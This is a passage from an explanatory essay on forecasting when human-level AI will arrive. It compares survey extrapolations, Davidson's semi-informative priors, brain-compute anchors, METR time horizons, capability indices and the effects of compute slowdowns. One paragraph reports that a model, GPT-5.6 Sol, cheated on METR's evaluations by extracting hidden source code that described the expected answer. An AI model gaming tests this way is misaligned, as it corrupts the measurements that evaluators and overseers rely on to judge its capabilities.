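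This makes Hanson's position more consistent but harder to defend. He says human-level AI requires the growth that supplies this enormous computing power, so he can no longer treat the power as a by-product of a long wait. He would have to explain why deliberate engineering needs so much more computing power than evolution did.

### Why a linear forecast can also be too early

Physical limits will prevent computing power from growing by a factor of 10^53, as Xu and Shulman acknowledged. If the price of computing had stopped falling in 2020 and only spending kept growing, at 3.5 percent a year, the largest training run after 372 years would use about 10^28 FLOP. The forecast would not look absurd in that case.

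The forecast would still be wrong because it relies on progress continuing at its past rate. If that rate depended on computing power growing tenfold every few years, progress will slow when that growth slows. Suppose every tenfold increase brings the same amount of progress, and human-level AI needs the 53 increases implied by the 372-year forecast. With economic growth alone, each increase would take 67 years, so the wait would be about 3,500 years. People can cite the growth of inputs to argue that 372 years is far too long, or the end of that growth to argue that it is far too short. The two sides disagree about how much input human-level AI needs, and the survey had no question about that.

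Research may also need growing inputs to keep progressing at the same rate. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer. One example is the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured. Thorstad adds that drug companies won more than 40 approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

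Davidson uses a standard economic model of this process, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make research easier and negative if they make it harder. When *φ* is below 1 and the number of researchers grows by *g* percent a year, technology eventually grows by *g*/(1 − *φ*) percent a year. For example, if *φ* is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology eventually grows by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

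Suppose each doubling of all the research ever done in a field brings the same amount of progress. While the number of researchers grows by 11 percent a year, the total doubles about every seven years, so five doublings take 33 years. If the number of researchers then stays constant, the next doubling takes about ten years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, so five doublings take about 300 years.

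Thorstad offers similar evidence about computing power. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of underground oil reservoirs. In each case, computing power use grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

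Performance in chess and Go is a poor test of whether progress is linear because of how players are rated. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead to a hundred to one. If a program gains the same number of points each year, its odds against its original version grow by the same factor each year. Its progress looks linear in rating points and exponential in odds, so the choice of scale partly determines whether exponential inputs seem to have produced "merely linear" gains.

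Inputs could also start to grow faster. When Harris (2024) summarized Thorstad's paper in *Summary*, a post on an online forum, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided AI can do most economically useful tasks and some of the output pays for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that diminishing returns were one of his five reasons for doubt, not a decisive obstacle, and that his paper was about intelligence, not the economy. Sevilla's mechanism would speed progress towards human-level AI mostly near the end, because AI has to be able to do most tasks before it can replace most workers. Partial automation of research could start the process earlier.

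Forecasts of human-level AI can depend heavily on assumptions about inputs such as computing prices and spending. In 2020 Cotra built a model that estimates when someone will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did), and her median was around 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' expectations for these inputs into the same model, which then gave only about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated that slower growth in computing power would delay one milestone from 2029 to 2033.

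### Counting years, researchers or computing power

If progress depends on inputs, a forecaster has to decide what to count as the passage of time. Davidson's report makes the same forecast using three different measures of time. The forecast deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are. It is based only on the fact that a serious field has been trying to build AGI since 1956 without yet succeeding, and on how fast that field's inputs have grown.

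Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, the method used earlier to estimate the chance of another AI winter. By the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because, applied in 1956, it would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

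He therefore replaces the rule with

1/(*N* + *m*),

where *N* is the number of failed attempts so far and 1/*m* is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds. To choose *m*, he looks at comparable projects. Ambitious scientific fields sometimes reach their goals within a few decades, so he wants at least a 5 percent chance of success in the first 50 years, which means a first-year chance of at least about 1/1,000. Technologies that transform work and society are very rare, which suggests a chance of no more than 1/100. He settles on 1/300. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is then 1 − 363/379, or 4.2 percent.

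So far each attempt has been a calendar year. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account of the same work, explains how he converts the other two inputs into attempts. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4 percent a year, so he counts each 4 percent increase in AI researchers as one attempt. His preferred source suggested that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11 percent a year, which makes almost three attempts a year.

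For computing power, he counts each 20 percent increase in the largest training run as one attempt. This conversion comes from image recognition, where better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computing power needed thus halved about five and a half times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. So 1 percent more research had about the same effect as 5 percent more computing power, and 4 percent more research had about the same effect as 20 percent more computing power.

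| Clock | What counts as one attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | One year | 1 | 4% | 1–9% |
| Researchers | 4 percent more AI researchers | Almost 3 | 8% | 2–15% |
| Training compute | 20 percent more in the largest run | About 3 to 5 | 15% | 2–22% |

A scale that counts more future attempts also counts more past failures, so the chance of success rises more slowly than the number of attempts. By Davidson's figures, the price of computing fell by a factor of 10^11 between 1956 and 2020, and spending on the largest run rose from an assumed $1 to $4.6 million. Together, these changes count as about 220 failed attempts. If prices fall another hundredfold by 2036 and spending reaches $100 million, there will be about 42 more attempts, and the formula gives a chance of roughly 7 percent. If spending reaches $100 billion instead,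 there will be about 80 more, and the chance is 13 percent. The table's 15 percent is higher because Davidson averages this method with others based on the brain and evolution.

Spending has already passed the lower of those assumptions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Measured in compute, then, years' worth of attempts happened much sooner than Davidson's cautious case allowed. The estimate based on calendar years doesn't account for this spending or for what AI systems became able to do in the meantime. Six more years without AGI lower its chance of AGI in the following ten years to 2.6 percent.

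The assumed chance of success in the first year matters even more than the choice of scale. On the calendar-year scale, lowering it from 1/300 to 1/1,000 reduces the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 percent to 1.5 percent. Davidson's weighted average over many versions of the model gives some probability to AGI being impossible, and puts the chance of AGI at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He calls the judgements behind these figures highly subjective.

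A reader commenting on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a post explaining the model, goes further and calls the model useless. The reader argues that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", and that the chance of success in one trial couldn't be used to estimate the chance in later ones. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of independent attempts. He compared his formula with a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two gave chances of success in the next attempt that were within a factor of two of each other, but only because neither includes an assumption about how many steps are left.

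The approach's main weakness for someone forecasting in 2026 is that it was designed to give a starting estimate before looking at AI systems themselves, and there is now much more evidence from them. It remains useful for showing that a long record of failure is weak evidence for a very late date. Davidson found that the failures up to 2020 could not by themselves justify putting the chance of human-level AI by 2036 much below 5 percent. A lower figure requires either great initial pessimism or evidence about how far today's systems still have to go.

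### The level missing from Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil avoids the saver's mistake because he plots computing speed per dollar on a logarithmic scale. But the saver knew the target was $10 billion, while Kurzweil has to supply his own. He adds a horizontal line for human ability and reads off the date where the curve crosses it. In 2001 he drew the line for one human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that speed by about 2023.

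Other people set the threshold at different levels. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and Davidson relies on a median estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls working out the right number a daunting task. According to *superintelligent ai is possible in the 2020s*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP per second.

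While exponential growth lasts, even a large error in the level of computing power taken as human-level shifts the forecast by surprisingly few years. If computing speed per dollar doubles every year, as Kurzweil reported in 2001, setting this level a thousand times too low makes the forecast only ten years too early. At the slower rate that Xu and Shulman used, tenfold every 7.7 years, the same mistake makes it 23 years too early. But the full range of estimates spans 16 orders of magnitude, which would take 53 years to cover at Kurzweil's rate and 123 years at the slower one.

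A brain's speed may also be the wrong milestone, because a computer that fast would still need a program worth running. To estimate the computation needed to find one, a forecaster might use the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing or the 10^41 FLOP of evolution. If the budget stays fixed and computing prices fall at the slower rate, the largest training run would reach the evolution estimate about 130 years after the upbringing estimate.

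Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue. He points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, machines use both energy and computation differently from brains. The dialogue opens with Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Critics replied that this was unfair, because Moravec had expected a supercomputer with a brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 machine that powerful only by 2030, and had treated the hardware as a precondition for the research.

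Computing power has been a much better guide to what AI systems can do than electricity supply has, so the comparison with energy is too dismissive. But Yudkowsky is right that matching a brain on one resource doesn't mean matching it in ability. Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Davidson's estimate for a human upbringing, and PaLM was nowhere near able to do all the cognitive work people do.

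## What today's measured rates of progress imply

Forecasters can now extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems do, as well as from the computing power that goes into them. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The AI Futures Project called them the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises how people use the measurements.

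METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs. AI agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The test consists of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

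*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent reliability, but only about 4 hours at 80 percent. If *H* is 16 hours, these two estimates make *β* equal to 1. On that curve, the model would complete a third of 32-hour tasks but reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

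A 50 percent horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate can vary widely from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series and its doubling time

Journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists METR's measurements for several well-known models. The table adds Mythos Preview.

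| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon's doubling time depends on which models a forecaster includes. It was about six months from GPT-4 to o1 and less than three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which moved the measurements to a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are about four months.

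A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is about seven doublings away from a horizon of one working year. At 80 percent reliability the horizon is 4 hours, which is about nine doublings away.

| Doubling time | To a working year at 50% | To a working year at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Four months | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
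| 196 days | 3.7 years | 4.8 years |

Counted from spring 2026, the 50 percent figures fall between late 2027 and the end of 2029. Raising the target from one working year to ten would add only between ten months and about two years.

Linear extrapolation of the same data gives a very different answer. The horizon rose by about 16 hours in the three years after GPT-4, or 5.3 hours a year. At that rate, it would take about another 370 years to reach a working year, almost exactly the median wait in Hanson's survey. But unlike a survey answer of "5 percent", this record is detailed enough to test which method fits better. METR compared them on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line.

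The good fit does not show how long the exponential growth will last. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. METR found no sign of slowing, but the data could not show where a ceiling might be because the early part of such a curve looks exponential.

### How precise the readings are

METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the original suite. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is almost four doublings above the lower, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, and the extrapolation to a working year starts at about that point.

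The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on how people's speeds vary, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A constant error of 2.3 times in the horizons would shift a forecast by only about five months at the recent pace of progress.

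An error that grows with task length would matter more. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, for example, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, which may explain part of the fast growth since 2024.

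Cheating by models has made some measurements hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

METR has since widened its tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon plot. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.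 This weakens the suspicion that the trend was about to end at the limit of the old task suite.

### Why a working year is not human-level AI

None of these calculations gives a date for human-level AI, because nobody has shown that a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Most of METR's tasks involve software and come with clear instructions. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For example, a model could have a horizon of a year in programming and a few hours in some other job.

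The people who set the standard also know less about each task than an employee would. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone familiar with the project. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Long tasks are also hard to find. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A year-long task has to be one piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Much of the difficulty in such projects is deciding what to do next, which is hard to score automatically.

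METR's November update included tasks that required more of this judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### A second measure of progress

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid relying on one set of tasks. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so a single score can hide differences between fields.

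Epoch AI estimates that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which matches METR's recent readings. This agreement supports the estimated pace, but both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

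The index has no agreed score for human ability, so a forecaster cannot get a date for human-level AI from it alone. At 15 points a year, a model starting from 166 would reach 200 in about two years, 250 in six and 300 in nine. A forecaster could choose any of these scores as human level, since the index compares models with each other.

The index may also overstate how general the progress is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and their training relies on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such answers.

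### Extrapolating NVIDIA's revenue

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a researcher writing for Epoch AI, tried to measure AI's progress by what companies pay for it. His target was the automation of all remote work, meaning every job people can do from home. He estimated that American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in such jobs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests a worldwide total of $30 trillion, but he lowered this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely. He then asked when the annual revenue of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, would reach that level.

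If the company's revenue kept growing by the same percentage, it would take 7 to 8 years to reach $20 trillion, which gives a date in the early 2030s. But Erdil noted that since early 2023, annualised revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that rate of $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which gives a date in the 2270s.

Erdil rejected both extremes and expected growth to continue but slow by around 30 percent with each doubling, which gave a median wait of about 20 years. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. He still gave a 30 percent chance that all remote work would be automated within ten years.

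The $20 trillion threshold is questionable, because AI might do the work for much less than people earn. If a tenth as much revenue were enough, the linear forecast would fall from 250 years to about 25, while the exponential one would fall by only three or four years. A more basic objection is that chip sales measure how much companies spend on AI, not how much work it does. Revenue can rise because investors expect automation and fall if they lose patience.

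### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Many forecasters shortened their AGI timelines in early 2025, then lengthened them later that year. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, traces the first shift to OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. Their gains in mathematics and coding led people to hope that the same training would improve AI at messier work, such as organising an event. By late 2025 it was clear that this mostly hadn't happened, even though the models had become much better at logic.

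Forecasters also learned that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from giving them longer to think. Longer thinking makes every use of a model more expensive, so companies could not keep increasing thinking time as quickly. The median forecast on Metaculus moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Wiblin was not fully convinced by the pessimists' reasoning, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an earlier method reached its limits.

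Forecasts moved earlier again during 2026, especially after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main estimate, that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

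If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from four months to about two, and seven doublings would take 15 months instead of 28. This helps explain the alarm that followed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all".

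But the evidence for a lasting acceleration is weak. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI. Naam says part of the rise was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites economists who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only about a sixth above Epoch AI's estimate for the industry.

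The table compares recent forecasts and what each refers to. The expert forecast comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | 2027 | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 (median) | One system that passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car |
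| Erdil, 2025 | About 2045 (median) | Automation of all remote work |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050 (median) | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

Hanson's own median forecast is about 2150, which is later than all of these but much earlier than the 2392 implied by the experts he surveyed. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent, so an unconditional median would be later than 2050.

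Kokotajlo's date is early even among people who expect rapid progress. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, which warns about short timelines, gives somewhat less than a 50 percent chance that AI able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027. Such an AI might not meet the other definitions in the table, although it might soon lead to one that did.

There is good evidence that experts have underestimated AI's test scores. Todd found this by comparing forecasts with results over 18 months, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another blog post, gives a more recent example. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration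 came from AI, the factor there was about 1.7. These misses are a reason to expect higher scores than experts predict, but they are weaker evidence about when AI will do most human work.

### Whether test scores outrun usefulness

Sceptics accept that scores have risen quickly but argue that usefulness has not kept up. Wiblin cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

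One reason is that an automatic test can pass work that people would reject. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. A brief web summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, either because the code was poor or because it didn't follow the project's conventions.

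Cost is another reason. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve the same improvement more cheaply than AI does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial of six models on speeding up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers needed about $2,500 worth of work for each one-percent gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were cheaper on any larger budget. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress, but newer models have appeared since.

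Measuring usefulness directly has become harder too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many software developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it difficult to compare how long each task takes with and without AI.

The sceptics' best evidence from 2026 comes from inside AI companies. Using data from OpenAI and Google, Naam estimated how long a real research task could be before AI's success rate fell below 80 percent. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long.

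Part of that gap comes from different ways of measuring human time. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about 3. He thinks the real-world horizon is also growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts, which would be a more serious problem for early forecasts.

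OpenAI's figures don't entirely support Naam on this point. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. The slower growth Naam describes is at 80 percent reliability between June and October, so AI may be getting better at difficult tasks faster than it becomes dependable on short ones.

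Both trends depend partly on which tasks OpenAI's researchers choose to give agents. The success rate will understate progress if they assign harder work as models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Success also varies by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

The date depends more on the rate of growth than on the size of the gap. Going from 16 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take a little over four years, compared with three years for METR's 80 percent horizon. If the real-world horizon doubles only once a year, it would take 13 years.

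## What a winter would do now that progress depends on computing power

During the earlier AI winters, computers kept getting cheaper because people bought them for uses other than AI. A laboratory whose budget stayed flat through the 1990s could still afford a much faster machine every few years. Today the computing power behind the leading AI models grows mainly because companies spend more on it, so a funding collapse would slow that growth directly.

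By a rough calculation, most of the growth in the largest training runs comes from increased spending. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the largest run in 2020 cost $3 million to $5 million, and that the cost had risen about 300-fold in the five years since. If computing gets ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, the rate Xu and Shulman used, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much computing after five years. Together, these changes make the largest run more than 1,300 times as big, a little over fourfold growth a year. With no increase in spending, it would have grown by 35 percent a year.

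### Limits on spending and construction

Kokotajlo made this estimate in a 2025 debate to show that the growth cannot last. Another 300-fold increase would raise the cost of a training run to about $500 billion in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford. He therefore expects progress to at least taper off if AI has not begun to automate the economy by the end of the decade. Human-level AI could then take much longer. Someone who accepts this argument can consistently believe that AGI will probably come soon but may be decades away if it doesn't.

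The year the money runs out is debatable. The four companies that spend most on data centres plan to invest well over $500 billion in total in 2026, so the sum no longer looks impossible for the industry as a whole. Kokotajlo, however, was describing a single run. A further 300-fold increase would cost about $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year, so richer companies can delay the limit by a few years at most. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, estimates that repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

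Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and putting the finished model into use. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but one that needs hundreds of thousands has to wait for new buildings, and beyond that for new power plants and chip factories.

| What a company has to do | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
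|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather fund a tenfold one and see whether the resulting models make money before deciding on the next. Each round takes longer than the last, so the delays accumulate. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power and was multiplying it by 2.2 each year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would be due around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

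This estimate is rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI thought the extra lead time per tenfold increase could plausibly be half what it had assumed. The delay also applies to a company's total computing power, so for a year or two the company could keep enlarging its training runs by giving them a bigger share of its machines.

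If funding collapsed, long lead times would soften the start of the winter but slow the recovery. Data centres that companies had already paid for would keep opening for a year or two after investors lost interest. Any chip factory postponed during the winter would still take four or five years to build afterwards.

### From slower growth in computing to slower progress

To estimate how much a slowdown in computing would delay AI progress, a forecaster needs to know how strongly progress depends on computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (November 2025), proposes an answer based on two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, doubled about every seven months. Over roughly the same period, the computing power that OpenAI used for research (experiments and training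 runs together) also grew at a steady percentage rate.

They then assumed that the time horizon depends on the training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* measures how much better algorithms stretch each unit of compute. If *A* doubles, a company gets the same model from half the computing power. Algorithms improve according to a version of Charles Jones's model of research, described earlier, with computing power for experiments (*E*) in place of researchers:

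d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

If *E* keeps growing at a constant rate, this equation eventually makes algorithms improve at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Suppose training and experiments each take a fixed share of the total, so that they grow equally fast. The growth rates are then related by

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of total compute

where *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. Since the time horizon and total compute both grew at constant rates, *ε* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the time horizon will grow in proportion to computing power, and halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

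But two quantities that each grow at a constant rate will look proportional whether or not one drives the other. The number of AI researchers also grew during these years. Whitfill and his co-authors therefore looked for a test in which computing power varied but algorithms stayed the same. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family contains models of different sizes trained in nearly the same way. If *ε* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope.

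The lines were fairly straight. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 percent of the variation within each group, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text and the largest would have benefited from more. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent. The estimated slope was about 0.45, so with unchanged algorithms, ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

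This supports the half of the argument about training compute, but it doesn't test the other half, that computing power for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and his co-authors cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which means that better algorithms contribute almost as much as larger training runs. With that value, ten times as much computing power for both purposes would eventually make the time horizon nearly eight times as long, instead of 2.8 times.

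Their conclusion changes little if progress also depends on the number of researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same equation, stopping the growth of computing power would eventually reduce the time horizon's growth by about 90 percent.

### Why harder milestones slip more

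Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their result to OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, as the press reported it in September 2025. In that projection, computing power stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They estimate that AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

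A slowdown delays harder milestones more because it slows only the work that remains when it starts. Suppose the growth of computing power halves at the start of 2028, and the speed of progress halves with it. A milestone due in 2027 on the old trend still arrives on time. One due at the start of 2029 arrives a year late, because the remaining year of progress now takes two. One due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late, because the remaining four years of progress take eight. Requiring higher reliability also increases the delay, just as requiring longer tasks does, because a model reaches 80 percent reliability on a given kind of task well after it reaches 50 percent.

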